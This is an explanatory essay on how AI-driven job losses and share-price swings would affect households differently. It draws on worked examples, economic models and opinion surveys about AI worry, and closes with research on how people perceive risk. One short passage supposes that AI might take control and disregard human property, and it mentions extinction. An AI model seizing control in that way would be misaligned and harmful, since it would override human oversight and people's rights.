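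For most people, the gain on shares would be much too small to make up for lost wages. A worker who loses $50,000 a year would need about $167,000 in shares for a 30% rise to replace one year's pay. About one US family in five owned shares directly in 2025, and the typical holding was $30,000 (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). A 30% rise on that holding is $9,000, or about nine weeks of the lost pay.

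The rise isn't guaranteed either. If the company's rivals buy the same AI, they may all cut prices until most of the $12 million goes to customers. Or the AI supplier may raise its fee, which would benefit its own shareholders instead. And if investors expected the savings, the share price rose before the dismissals, so anyone who buys now has missed that gain. Shares protect their owner against job loss when machines do the work more cheaply, companies keep the savings and the market hadn't fully expected it. They don't protect against losing a job in an ordinary slump, when profits and share prices usually fall too.

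### Future pay as an asset

A job that pays $50,000 a year for 30 years will bring in $1.5 million, but money due later is worth less than money in hand, which can earn a return. At 3% a year after inflation, $50,000 due in a year is worth about $48,500 today, because that sum would grow to $50,000 by then. The same amount due in 30 years is worth about $20,600. Adding up all 30 payments gives

50,000 × (1 − 1.03⁻³⁰) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 980,000.

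A worker with this job and $3,000 in the bank therefore has more than 99% of their resources in one asset. An investor with that large a share in one company could quickly sell most of it and buy stock in 500 others. A worker can't sell half a career, because the buyer couldn't force them to keep working, and a bookkeeper can't spread the risk by working in hundreds of occupations at once. Insurers don't generally cover a fall in demand for an occupation, because the people with most reason to expect one would be the first to buy, and the claims would arrive together.

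This asset can lose value while the pay stays the same. If there is a 2% chance each year that the job disappears and the worker never earns again, the expected value of the 30 years of pay drops from about $980,000 to $760,000. That assumption is harsh, because most people who lose a job find another, but it shows how somebody still in work can reasonably feel poorer after reading a forecast. The value can also rise if AI makes a worker more productive and the employer raises their pay in return.

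### Three households in four futures

Three hypothetical households depend on wages and savings to different degrees. A bookkeeper takes home $50,000 a year, spends $48,000 and has $3,000 in the bank. A retired engineer has no wages and covers $36,000 a year in spending entirely from $900,000 in share funds. A lawyer takes home $250,000 a year, spends $200,000 and has $40,000 in the bank. The bookkeeper and the lawyer each have 30 years of work ahead.

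Ranking the three by savings plus future pay is a poor guide to how they would fare. The bookkeeper has $983,000, slightly more than the engineer's $900,000. The lawyer is far ahead of both, with future pay worth about $4.9 million.

| | Job lost, shares up 30% | Job kept, shares down 40% | Job lost, shares down 40% | Catastrophe kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | Savings last about three weeks | No direct loss | Savings last about three weeks | Death |
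| Retired engineer | Fund grows to $1,170,000 | Fund falls to $540,000 | Fund falls to $540,000 | Death |
| Lawyer | Savings last about ten weeks | No direct loss | Savings last about ten weeks | Death |

When jobs disappear and share prices rise, the engineer has no job to lose and gains $270,000, more than five years of the bookkeeper's pay. The bookkeeper may miss next month's rent. The lawyer earns five times as much as the bookkeeper, but has savings that would last only about seven weeks longer. The lawyer has more spending to cut, and the $40,000 in savings would last ten months on the bookkeeper's budget, though a large mortgage may make such deep cuts impossible.

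When jobs are safe but shares fall, the engineer is the one at risk. If the fund earns 3% a year after inflation, $900,000 can cover spending of $36,000 a year for about 47 years, but $540,000 can cover it for only about 20. That could be enough for an engineer of 80, but one who retired at 58 might have to look for work, possibly in a profession that AI has changed a lot since then.

Each of these three households depends on a single source of income, so losing both jobs and share values is no worse for them than losing that one source. It is much worse for people who rely on both wages and savings, such as an office worker who earns $80,000 a year and has $200,000 in a retirement fund. If she loses her job while shares rise 30%, the fund gains $60,000, which is nine months' pay. If she loses it while shares fall 40%, the fund loses $80,000, and she is probably looking for work at the same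 time as many other people. The difference between the two outcomes is $140,000, so she has the most reason to care whether AI pushes jobs and share prices in opposite directions.

The last column is the same for everyone, except that the young lose more years of life.

### Who owns the shares

The retired engineer is an unusual case. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* (Liverance, 2026) reports that a household with $1 million in shares is wealthier than about four in five American families, and the engineer has slightly less than that. Most households are more like the bookkeeper. *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock* (Duprey, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, Americans were earning $13.5 trillion a year in wages and $4.7 trillion from assets.

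The assets are also concentrated among few households. International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026) cites Federal Reserve estimates that, in the same quarter, the richest 1% of households held 50.9% of company shares and mutual funds and the bottom half held 0.6%. Duprey puts the two amounts at $32.9 trillion and $374 billion. With roughly 130 million households in the country, that averages about $25 million per household in the top 1% and less than $6,000 per household in the bottom half. A 30% rise would add about $7.6 million to the average holding in the top 1% and about $1,700 to the average in the bottom half.

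Small changes in the bottom half's share of the stock market mean little. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), a data series last updated in June, put it at 1.1% both at the end of 2025 and in the first quarter of 2026. Poorer households are unlikely to have lost nearly half their share in the next three months. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that the estimates combine national totals with a survey conducted every three years, and that statisticians forecast the distribution for quarters after the latest survey. By either figure, the bottom half owns almost none of the market.

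Headline figures on share ownership depend on which assets they count. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* count shares in private companies along with listed ones, so the top 1% includes founders and owners of family firms as well as stock market investors. The accounts put workplace retirement plans, such as 401(k)s, in a separate category for pensions. Many ordinary workers hold shares only through such plans, and 61% of adults in the Federal Reserve's household survey had a tax-favoured retirement account. The headline figures therefore understate how many people have a stake in the market. But retirement money is a poor substitute for a bank balance at 40, when withdrawing it usually means paying tax and a penalty.

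Owners also have more at risk than they used to. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that shares made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000. At that level, a 40% fall in share prices would wipe out about 13% of all household wealth, and the richest households would bear most of the loss. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that most families made moderate gains in income and wealth but that a growing minority seemed to be in financial stress.

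### How automation moves income from labour to capital

Economists usually describe production as a set of tasks. When automation moves a task from a worker to a machine, the income from that task goes to the machine's owner, which lowers labour's share of income. But cheaper production also raises demand for the tasks people still do, which can raise their wages, so economists can't tell from the theory alone whether workers end up worse off.

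*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models both possibilities. "Incomplete markets" means that people can't insure themselves against some risks, here the loss of a well-paid skill. Households in the model are either high-skilled or low-skilled, can move between the two, and save when they can. Firms automate until doing more would cost more than it saved. What they save on wages, minus the cost of the technology, is profit from automation, and part of it goes to households in proportion to the capital they own. A low-skilled household with plenty of capital therefore has some protection.

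In the adverse scenario, AI displaces a lot of low-skilled work, makes old equipment obsolete and makes it harder to move up, while ownership is narrow. Total consumption falls to 49% of what it would be without automation. In the favourable scenario, AI raises productivity more, displaces fewer people and leaves more old equipment usable, and ownership is wider. Consumption rises to 118% of the no-automation level. The results depend heavily on these assumptions. Neither scenario is a forecast, and Bayraktar describes the adverse one as a stress test.

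The adverse scenario still shows that wealth reduces low-skilled households' losses from automation but does not come close to eliminating them. Low-skilled pay falls by 78%. Low-skilled households with the least wealth consume 65% less than they would with the same wealth and no automation, while those with the most consume 41% less.

In the model, savings protect wealthy low-skilled households mainly by giving them something to live on for a while. On the model's scale, the average such household spends about 0.83 a year but receives only about 0.17 in pay and investment returns, so it is running down its savings. Automation profits add just half a percentage point to the yearly return on its capital. However, the model has no share price, so it leaves out sudden rises in the value of shares people already owned, such as the one that gained the retired engineer $270,000.

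High-skilled households in this scenario resemble the lawyer. Their pay rises by 42%, yet even the wealthiest of them consume 31% less, presumably in part because they could drop into the low-skilled group at any time and have to save for that possibility.

Bayraktar also estimates where the current US economy falls between the two scenarios, and places it close to the border, slightly on the adverse side. This is weak evidence because the figures for AI's effect on workers' income are assumptions. A more useful calculation of what shareholders do with their gains assumes that 87.4% of an extra dollar of AI profit goes to owners who spend less than a cent of each dollar they gain, and the rest to people who spend 7.5 cents. The extra dollar then adds about 1.6 cents of consumer spending. Owners may invest the remainder, which also creates some jobs, but such low spending gives less reason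 to expect that the savings from automation will soon return to workers as demand for new services. There is much more reason to expect this when the savings reach customers as lower prices.

### Whether capital will matter more after human-level AI

The writer Rudolf Laine argues that capital will matter more than ever with advanced AI, while some people say that money will stop mattering once AI can do everything. By capital, Laine means productive assets, such as factories and data centres, and the money that can buy them. The argument assumes AI that does nearly all paid work better, faster or more cheaply than people, so most human labour has almost no market value. Money would still exist because even a very rich economy has limits, and people who trade with one another need prices.

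Laine first argues that with AI, money would buy results more reliably. At present, a rich investor has to find talented people, judge them correctly and persuade them to come, and often fails. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, yet fell far behind. An AI as good as a star researcher can work in a thousand places at once without needing to be persuaded, and anyone who can pay for the computers can have it.

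People without capital would lose most of their bargaining power. Workers can strike, and governments that depend on a skilled and productive population have reason to educate it and keep it reasonably content. That reason would weaken if AI ran the economy and the army. Talented outsiders would also lose their usual way to advance, because an investor who now backs a young founder could instead fund hundreds of companies run by AI. People who owned capital when this began would keep their advantage, and hardly anyone else could catch up.

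Laine thinks that governments could pay everyone an income and that most people might live very comfortably, but in a static society where birth decides a person's position. Laine doubts that politics would equalise wealth, because past large reductions in inequality mostly followed wars, revolutions, state collapses and epidemics. That record is discouraging about the distribution of wealth and power, but a rich enough society could keep everyone comfortable without equalising either.

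The weakest part of the argument is its starting assumption. If people remain better or cheaper than AI at even a modest share of paid work, employers will still need them, and they will keep some bargaining power. Some economists would add that people could find work even if AI were better at everything, because AI would be most useful specialising in what it does best. But that work might not pay a living wage, so people who own land or machines would still have an advantage.

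Small savers have only limited reason for comfort. The retired engineer with $900,000 would be much better off than a neighbour with no savings, but the money wouldn't buy much influence if a few owners controlled the data centres.

A wage earner who believes Laine can save more while wages last. If the lawyer saves the $50,000 left over each year and earns 3% on it, the household will have about $312,000 after five years, enough for 19 months at its current spending. The bookkeeper, doing the same with $2,000 a year, would have about $14,000, enough for three and a half months. The lawyer's current savings would last only ten weeks, so a high income is no protection in itself, but it can let a household build up savings fairly quickly.

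### What shares may not protect against

The comparison so far leaves out prices, which AI may lower. Cheaper goods would help even people who own no shares. If the bookkeeper's pay fell by 20% and prices fell by 30%, the pay would buy 14% more than before. Falling prices are the best reason to doubt that lower wages must leave workers poorer, but they help much less once wages stop. Suppose the bookkeeper spends 40% of the budget on rent, which stays the same, and the price of everything else halves. Monthly costs drop from $4,000 to $2,800, and $3,000 in savings lasts a little over a month instead of three weeks. Cheaper goods also help the engineer, who still has money to spend.

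The value of shares also depends on how much the law allows their owners to keep. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, asks how productive AI would have to become before a government could fund a transfer worth 11% of national output, enough for a basic income. In a model with US figures, AI would have to be about five to seven times as productive as current automation if the government collects roughly 15% of the income that AI brings to owners of capital, or about 3.2 times if it collects 33%. Going from 33% to full nationalisation lowers the requirement by less than going from 15% to 33%. The government doesn't have to rely on taxes, and Nayebi points to Singapore and Abu Dhabi, where public funds own assets and receive the returns.

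The model shows that a policy could give the bookkeeper some of the protection that the engineer gets from owning shares, although it leaves out any new jobs that AI might create and does not forecast when a transfer will become affordable. The engineer would pay for part of the policy. If the public share rose from 15% to 33%, private owners would keep $67 of every $100 of this income instead of $85, a cut of about a fifth. A saver who feels safe from AI may therefore have good reason to worry about how voters will respond to it.

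Competition creates a similar conflict. In Nayebi's model, a few dominant AI companies make larger profits, which gives the government more to tax and shareholders larger returns. Stronger competition shrinks those profits and passes more of the benefit on as lower prices. The bookkeeper gains as a customer, but there is less money for a transfer and for the engineer's fund.

Even if owners as a group do very well, a particular fund may not. An index fund buys shares in a list of companies, usually in proportion to their market value, and the companies that gain most from AI may be missing from that list because they are private, foreign or not yet founded. Suppose the winners make up a fifth of a fund and triple in value, while AI rivals reduce the value of its other holdings by 40%. The fund rises by 8%. Without the winners, it falls by 40%, which puts the engineer in the second column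 of the table even during an AI boom. A fund that covers the whole world reduces this risk, but it can't include companies whose shares the public can't buy.

Savings won't help if AI kills everyone, as Boaz Barak replied to a reader who pictured him on a hill above a tsunami. In a smaller disaster, savings might help a family move or stock up on food. But they might become worthless even if everybody survived, should AI take control and have no reason to respect human property.

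## Whether people with savings worry less about AI

Savings can support a household during a job search, but they can't protect it from human extinction. If people judged AI only by how it might harm them, savers would worry less than others about losing a job but roughly as much about catastrophe. Those with savings in shares might also worry more about a market crash.

A proper test would measure, in a large sample, how much money people could spend right away, what they earn, and how much they worry about each kind of harm from AI. No published survey appears to do all of that. Some surveys group people by share ownership but cover the economy rather than AI. Others cover AI but compare the public with professional investors or group workers by pay.

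### How shareholders feel about the economy

The University of Michigan surveys American consumers every month and combines their answers to five questions into a sentiment index. The questions cover the household's finances over the past year and the next, business conditions over the next year and the next five, and whether it is a good time to buy large household goods. None is about AI, so the index can only be used to test a weaker prediction, that people with a lot of shares feel more secure in general.

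People with savings worried less about AI in early 2026. The University of Michigan's *Sentiment stagnates, wealth gaps grow* (2026) reports that in February consumer sentiment rose among the largest shareholders and fell among people with no shares, which left the national index almost unchanged at 56.6. By then, sentiment was more than 30% higher among the wealthiest consumers than among people without shares. The university attributed this gap to wealthier and higher-income consumers feeling less vulnerable to possible risks in the economy.

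A single month's figures can't show that the shares caused the difference. People with large holdings tend to be older and better educated, and cheerful people may be more willing to invest. Changes over time are more informative, because people's age and education change little between April and October. *Consumer sentiment is sinking across the board* (Ma, 2025) reports that shareholders' mood fell sharply in April 2025, when President Trump's tariffs shocked the markets, and improved from May onwards, while the mood of people without shares kept getting worse. The university's researchers concluded that high share prices improve the mood only of people who own shares.

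The monthly figures for large shareholders are noisy, though. In early November 2025, during a federal government shutdown, the national index fell from 53.6 to 50.3 while sentiment among the top third of shareholders rose 11%. That rise had vanished by the end of the month, when the University of Michigan published *With end of shutdown and worries over high prices*. The university considers a monthly change in the national index statistically significant only if it is at least 4.8 points. For a group a third the size of the national sample, the threshold would be about 8 points, and an 11% rise from a reading of 60 is less than 7 points. The February gap, at 15 points or more in the example above, is much harder to attribute to chance.

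In the University of Michigan Surveys of Consumers' *Preliminary Results for October 2026* (2026), the national sentiment index was little changed at 46.3, but sentiment fell steeply among lower-income consumers and people with small share portfolios. Joanne Hsu, who directs the surveys, noted that these groups have fewer resources to cope with rising prices. This pattern would be expected if savings reduce worry, although the threat here was the cost of living, not AI.

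A month later the pattern reversed. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Consumers Are Now Worried About an AI Bubble, Michigan Survey Says* that the preliminary November index rose to 51.0 from a final 48.0 in October. Households with little or moderate wealth became more upbeat, while sentiment fell 5% among the largest shareholders. Hsu linked their fall to turbulent markets, which is plausible, but 5% of a reading of 60 is only 3 points, so the fall could easily be chance. It would also have left most of a gap like February's in place, since a group that starts 30% ahead and drops 5% is still more than 23% ahead if the others don't change.

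### What happened when AI shares fell

The interviews for those preliminary figures ended on 2 November, just before the worst of the losses. On 5 November the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.36%, and the Nasdaq Composite, which contains more technology companies, fell 5.52%. By the middle of the month AI shares had lost $6 trillion in value, according to International Business Times' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (2026), and pension funds were checking how much they had lost. The selling continued, and CBS News' *6 reasons stocks are falling, and what you should do about it* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 was heading for its seventh daily loss in a row, the longest run since February 2020.

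Consumer sentiment still improved nationally. onvista's *USA* (2026) reports a final November index of 51.5, slightly above the preliminary figure. Hsu said that cheaper petrol had improved the finances of consumers with little wealth and, to a lesser extent, those with moderate wealth. The preliminary December figure rose to 55.7. Econbrowser's *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026) shows that Republicans' expectations moved in the opposite direction from those of Democrats and independents after the midterm elections. A separate measure of consumer confidence also jumped in November, which ABC News' *US consumer confidence soars as election uncertainty ends, gas prices fall* (2026) attributes to cheaper petrol and the end of uncertainty about the election.

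It makes sense that a $6 trillion loss barely changed the average mood, since the poorer half of American households own almost no shares, but many of them buy petrol every week. The episode also shows that the index is an unreliable measure of feelings about AI, because petrol prices and an election can easily outweigh anything that happens to AI companies.

In early November, Hsu reported "growing anxiety over a possible AI bubble" among interviewees, and said at the end of the month that this concern was still growing. These reports are based on people's free comments, and as Ehsan points out, the survey results include no percentage for them. By comparison, about 57% of consumers mentioned without prompting that high prices had eroded their living standards.

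Fear of a bubble is also nearly the opposite of the main fears in the debate about AI. People who expect a bubble to burst think AI companies will earn less than their share prices assume, perhaps because the technology will disappoint, while people who expect to lose their jobs to AI think it will work well enough to replace them. An investor who sells her AI shares in a panic may worry little about unemployment or extinction.

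Shareholders can have a financial reason to dislike warnings about AI. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, and the Nasdaq fell 147 points the next Monday, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). That was well under 1% of the index, and shares fall for many reasons. But a long delay would cost the owners of AI companies far more, while it might save a call-centre worker's job for a few years. This difference probably affects how each of them feels about a slowdown, even if they agree about the danger.

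### Professional investors expect both progress and job losses

Just Capital, a non-profit that rates companies on how they treat workers, customers and communities, reports three surveys about AI in *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026). The share of investors who expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years was 80% in autumn 2025, 94% in January 2026 and 76% in April 2026. Among the public, the share rose each time, from 58% in the first survey to 70% in the third.

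These investors manage other people's money for a living and were not surveyed as household savers. About half of those in the latest wave were portfolio managers or directors at institutions, and the rest were analysts or did related work. Just Capital's report gives no figures for their own savings. A young analyst with student debt might have less saved than a retired plumber and be more likely to see AI change their job.

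The sample also included only about 100 investors. With so few, the drop from 94% to 76% is too large to be chance, but the difference between 80% and 76% could be. The latest gap between investors and the public could be chance too, because it is 6 points and chance alone could produce a gap of roughly 9. So investors were clearly more positive than the public in autumn 2025, by 22 points, but may not have been by April 2026.

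The figure for the public needs a correction that would widen the gap again. Just Capital surveyed only adults who used AI or had some interest in it, and about a fifth of the people it approached did not qualify. If only 30% of them expected AI to be good for society, the figure for all adults would be 62% instead of 70%.

On particular harms, the investors were often gloomier than the public.

| Just Capital, April 2026 | Investors | Public |
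|---|---|---|
| AI will be a net positive for society within five years | 76% | 70% |
| AI will have a positive effect on innovation | 96% | 70% |
| AI will increase unemployment | 82% | about 58% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the environment | 57% | 35% |
| Most likely result for jobs in 2–3 years: large-scale losses | 20% | 30% |
| Most likely result for jobs in 2–3 years: fewer entry-level positions | 60% | 29% |

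More than four in five investors expected AI to raise unemployment, yet three quarters thought it would do society more good than harm, so at least 58% must have believed both. The two beliefs are consistent if someone expects innovation to bring large benefits, or thinks that most people who lose work will find more. But this makes "net positive" a bad measure of calm, because a person can think AI will be good on balance and still expect it to hurt a great many people, especially if they don't expect to be among them.

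The investors expected milder effects on jobs than the public did in one respect. Most of them expected companies to hire fewer beginners, and only a fifth expected large-scale job losses, although that share had doubled since January. The public was split almost evenly between these two expectations. A shortage of entry-level jobs doesn't directly threaten a 50-year-old portfolio manager, though it is a serious problem for a 22-year-old.

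Just Capital's results are also weak evidence that rising share prices make investors less anxious. The share of investors who rated safety and security as a top concern fell from 62% in autumn 2025 to 50% in January 2026, when AI shares were doing well, and returned to 62% in April. Concern about social stability fell from 58% to 38%, then rose to 55%. Just Capital attributed the January dip partly to the strong market. But before the April survey, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release, and a widely read memo described how AI might damage the economy. Three waves and about 100 investors are too few to separate the effect of the market from the effect of the news, and the changes in safety concern are small enough to be due to chance.

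The third group in the survey, 105 company executives and board members, was the most positive about AI, and its views changed the least. In the three waves, 93%, 90% and 90% of them expected AI to be good for society. Many of them are probably wealthy, so this fits the idea that wealth makes people worry less about AI, but they also decided to buy the technology, which could explain their optimism just as well.

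### Lower pay goes with more fear for one's own job

Polls of workers have a different weakness, because they record pay rather than savings. The most useful one comes from Groundwork Collaborative, a left-leaning economic policy group, and the polling company Ipsos, which surveyed 1,533 US adults in the workforce between 11 and 16 June 2026. Groundwork's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that four in ten workers earning over $100,000 believed AI would help them and improve their job. Among workers earning less than $50,000, more than one in five thought it would make their job worse, and a further 10% thought it would replace their job. Only 5% of high earners expected to be replaced.

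About 10% of the low-paid expected to be replaced, compared with about 5% of the high-paid. The difference is probably real if each group contained a few hundred people, but the large majority of both groups did not expect to be replaced.

When Groundwork and Ipsos asked about work in general, two thirds of workers expected AI to make it worse by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on people, and this share was similar across income and education groups. Higher-paid workers were more confident about their own jobs but not more optimistic about everyone else's. This fits an explanation based on personal stakes, in which well-paid workers read the same news as everybody else and drew the same conclusion about the country, but felt fairly safe in their own position.

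Experience with AI at work, rather than money, could explain why some people worry less. Half of the workers who earned less than $50,000 and had no college degree never used AI at work, while 80% of graduates used it at least occasionally. People who use AI every week may feel confident because of what they have seen it do, regardless of their pay. Alternatively, employers may have given AI to well-paid staff as an assistant while describing it to everyone else as a way to save money.

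Low-paid workers seem much more frightened in a larger poll. In October and November 2025, the polling company HarrisX and Merit America, a non-profit that trains workers, questioned 3,048 people who earned under $50,000. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* reports that 49% thought they could lose their job to AI and 56% thought they might have to change jobs because of it. Seven in ten would halt work on AI if the technology threatened large numbers of jobs.

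The 49% here and the 10% in the Groundwork poll describe workers in the same pay range, about seven months apart. Fear is unlikely to have dropped by four fifths in that time. The wording explains most of the difference, since HarrisX counted people who thought they *could* lose their job and Ipsos counted people who thought AI *would* replace it. A worker who puts the chance at 20% should say yes to the first and no to the second. The HarrisX figure also can't be used to compare the low-paid with others, because the poll included no higher-paid workers. Merit America has an interest in the finding that 86% would take part in free training, though it could easily be true anyway.

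Both Groundwork and Just Capital found that Americans expect owners to benefit most from AI. In the Groundwork poll, 51% of workers said that the use of AI at work would mostly or only benefit business owners and executives, while 6% said the same of workers. In Just Capital's survey, 72% of the public said that AI benefits shareholders and 32% said that it benefits workers. Just Capital's figure for workers is higher because it asked about each group separately, so people could say yes to both. Neither poll shows whether people who own shares feel better about AI as a result.

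### Why pay can't stand in for savings

Pay and savings go together, so a difference by pay might really be a difference by savings. In the Federal Reserve's household survey, 75% of adults in the highest income group had a three-month fund, against 21% in the lowest. Suppose that pay has no effect at all on worry, and that 20% of people with such a fund are worried about AI and 50% of people without one. Then

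high-income group: 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 50% = 27.5%

low-income group: 0.21 × 20% + 0.79 × 50% = 43.7%.

A pollster who asked only about income would find a 16-point gap in worry between high and low earners, but couldn't tell whether pay or savings caused it. To find out, the pollster would have to compare people who earn the same but have different amounts saved.

The distinction matters most for people with high pay and little wealth, who have several reasons to be anxious. One is that they have more income to lose. A 10% chance of losing a $40,000 salary for a year is an expected loss of $4,000. With a $180,000 salary, even a 5% chance is an expected loss of $9,000.

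Unemployment benefits also replace a smaller share of a high salary, because American states cap them. If a state pays half of previous wages up to a limit of $500 a week, someone who earned $52,000 a year gets half their pay, and someone who earned $180,000 gets about 14%. The higher earner's mortgage and school fees stay the same. There may also be few other employers who offer similar pay, and those few may be using the same AI.

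High earners are also more likely to have desk jobs, where they can watch AI get better at their own work. A lawyer who sees a model draft a decent contract in two minutes may be both impressed and alarmed, while a roofer who has never used one has less reason to be either.

A quarter of high-income adults lack three months' savings, so a survey that found high earners unusually nervous about their jobs would not show that savings fail to reassure people. The nervous respondents might be those with less than that saved. In February 2026, higher-income consumers expected much better personal finances on average than lower-income ones, according to the University of Michigan, but a minority of them could still have been worried. Money may not be the main influence on how much people worry, since their beliefs about AI seem to predict it better than their income does.

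### Experiments that gave people shares

Even a survey that measured savings well couldn't establish whether owning shares makes people more optimistic about AI. The optimism may come first, since someone who expects AI to make the economy boom has a reason to buy shares. An experiment could avoid this problem by giving shares to people chosen at random and later comparing how much they worry about AI with how much people who got none do.

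Before Israel's 2015 election, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave likely voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks, without any political message. The people who received assets became more likely than a control group to vote for parties that supported the peace process. The sums were too small for anyone to gain much by voting a particular way. In *Valuing Peace* (2019), Jha and Shayo concluded that following the market had made people more aware of what conflict could cost the whole economy.

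*How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (2021), by Yotam Margalit and Moses Shayo, reports a similar experiment in England. Participants received money to invest over six weeks. Those who invested in shares moved to the right on policy and on questions about personal responsibility, equality and whether people deserve what they earn. The change seemed to come from growing familiarity with markets and less distrust of them.

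Neither experiment asked about AI, but they suggest that owning shares could affect people's views of it in two different ways. If the English result applied to AI, new shareholders might become less keen on taxing AI profits to support people who had lost their jobs. If the Israeli result did, they might pay more attention to anything that could wreck the economy, and some might start to think about an AI catastrophe for the first time. Owning shares made the Israeli voters take a danger more seriously, contrary to the common view that investors have less reason to worry.

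The experiments also don't test the effect of having savings to fall back on. Trading with a small sum for a few weeks can change how someone thinks about markets, but the sum is too small to cover rent during a long job search. To test whether savings reduce the fear of losing a job, researchers would need to give people several months' living costs or compare winners of large and small lottery prizes.

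*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) is an experiment on AI itself that is under way or recently finished. The trial, at Cornell University, was planned to run from 16 to 27 June 2026 with 1,500 people. Bottan and Preuss submitted the design to a public registry on 13 June, before the trial began, which makes it harder to change the question after seeing the answers. They have not posted any results.

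Each participant watches one of three short videos. One explains how technology can replace workers, another how it can make them more productive, and the third, for comparison, covers an unrelated idea in economics. Participants then answer questions about jobs, incomes, their own prospects, redistribution and the regulation of AI, and can opt in to learning new skills. A random half read a phrase about advances in AI tools before the questions, to get them thinking about AI.

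Near the end, half of the participants, again chosen at random, read that economists think AI may raise the returns to owning businesses, shares, software and data centres, and that richer households own most of these. The other half read nothing. Everyone then answers questions about wealth inequality and taxes on capital.

Participants answer the questions about their job and AI regulation before they read the information about capital, so it can only affect their later answers about wealth and taxes. With about 750 people in each half, the trial should usually detect an effect of 7 percentage points or more on a yes-or-no question, such as whether they support taxing capital. But the trial doesn't give anyone savings, and reading that rich people own data centres is very different from owning part of one.

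The videos may be more useful for understanding worry. If people become gloomier about their own prospects after learning how machines replace workers, and more cheerful after learning how machines help workers, then a few minutes of explanation can change how worried people are without any change in their savings.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to have compared worry about AI among people with the same pay but different liquid savings. It also seems that no one has asked savers and wage-dependent workers separate questions about how likely they are to lose their own job, how likely a catastrophe is, and how much each possibility troubles them. Without those answers, researchers cannot tell whether a calm saver expects less harm or expects to get through it.

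The autumn of 2026 would have been a good time to test whether savings affect how much people worry about AI. Shares lost trillions of dollars within weeks while AI kept improving, so some savers lost wealth for reasons that had little to do with how dangerous the technology was. A researcher could have asked the same people the same few questions in October and again in December. If the savers who lost money had become more afraid of losing their jobs but had not changed their estimate of the chance that AI would kill everyone, that would have been good evidence that savings affect how afraid people feel but not what they predict AI will do.

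## How people judge the size of a danger

Two people with the same pay and savings can still disagree about how dangerous AI is, and probably neither has tried to estimate a probability. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge dangers they can't calculate. They have several overlapping explanations, all of which have critics.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The engineer Chauncey Starr had proposed using economic data to work out how much risk people accept in return for a benefit. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people directly. The 76 participants, all members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They also rated each one on nine scales, including how voluntary the risk is, how much control people have over it, how new it is and whether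 it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

Many of the ratings were correlated. Hazards that seemed new usually also seemed poorly understood, for example, so one score could represent both. Two such scores, dread and unfamiliarity, captured most of what the nine scales measured. A hazard is high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and high on unfamiliarity if it seems new and little known to both scientists and the people exposed to it. Later studies have repeatedly found a third factor, the number of people exposed, according to the review *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* Nuclear power was rated near the bad end of almost every scale, which helps explain why it frightened people at least as much as cars did, even though cars had killed far more people.

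Psychologists call this approach psychometric because it measures perceptions with rating scales. It predicts that people will see AI as dangerous because it is new, hard to understand and outside most people's control. It also predicts that AI will seem safer as people get used to it, whether or not it becomes safer. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for three years may find AI ordinary, even though the models have become far more capable in that time.

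The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg thought the approach explained much less than its supporters believed. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* estimates that it explains about 20% of the variation in perceived risk, and attributes its apparent success to a "statistical illusion". Researchers had analysed each hazard's average rating, which hides disagreement between people. Suppose the average ratings of different hazards have a variance of 1, and individual ratings of each hazard have a variance of 3 around its average. The total variance is then 4. If dread and unfamiliarity explain 80% of the variance between the averages, they explain 0.8 out of 4, or 20%, of the variance in individual ratings.

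Sjöberg also thought the scales left things out, and *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (Sjöberg, 2002) adds the sense that a technology tampers with nature, which could matter for a machine that talks like a person. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (Sjöberg, 2006) complains that researchers kept using the same misleading method. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) defends the approach, reporting that its factors reveal more about individuals than critics had thought. Even so, the approach explains why people fear nuclear power more than lawnmowers better than it explains why some people fear AI and others don't.

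### Ease of recall

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their experiments, people heard a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. When the psychologists asked 99 listeners whether the list had contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

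The shortcut usually works, because common things are easier to remember. It fails when some events get far more attention than others. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked students and League of Women Voters members how often 41 causes of death occurred in the United States. Respondents judged homicide to be about as common as death from stroke, although stroke killed roughly 11 times as many people.

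If people judge AI this way, they are likely to underrate dangers that have never happened. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They estimate that 9% of the British public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. When the polling company YouGov offered people a list of causes in 2023, about 17% picked AI.

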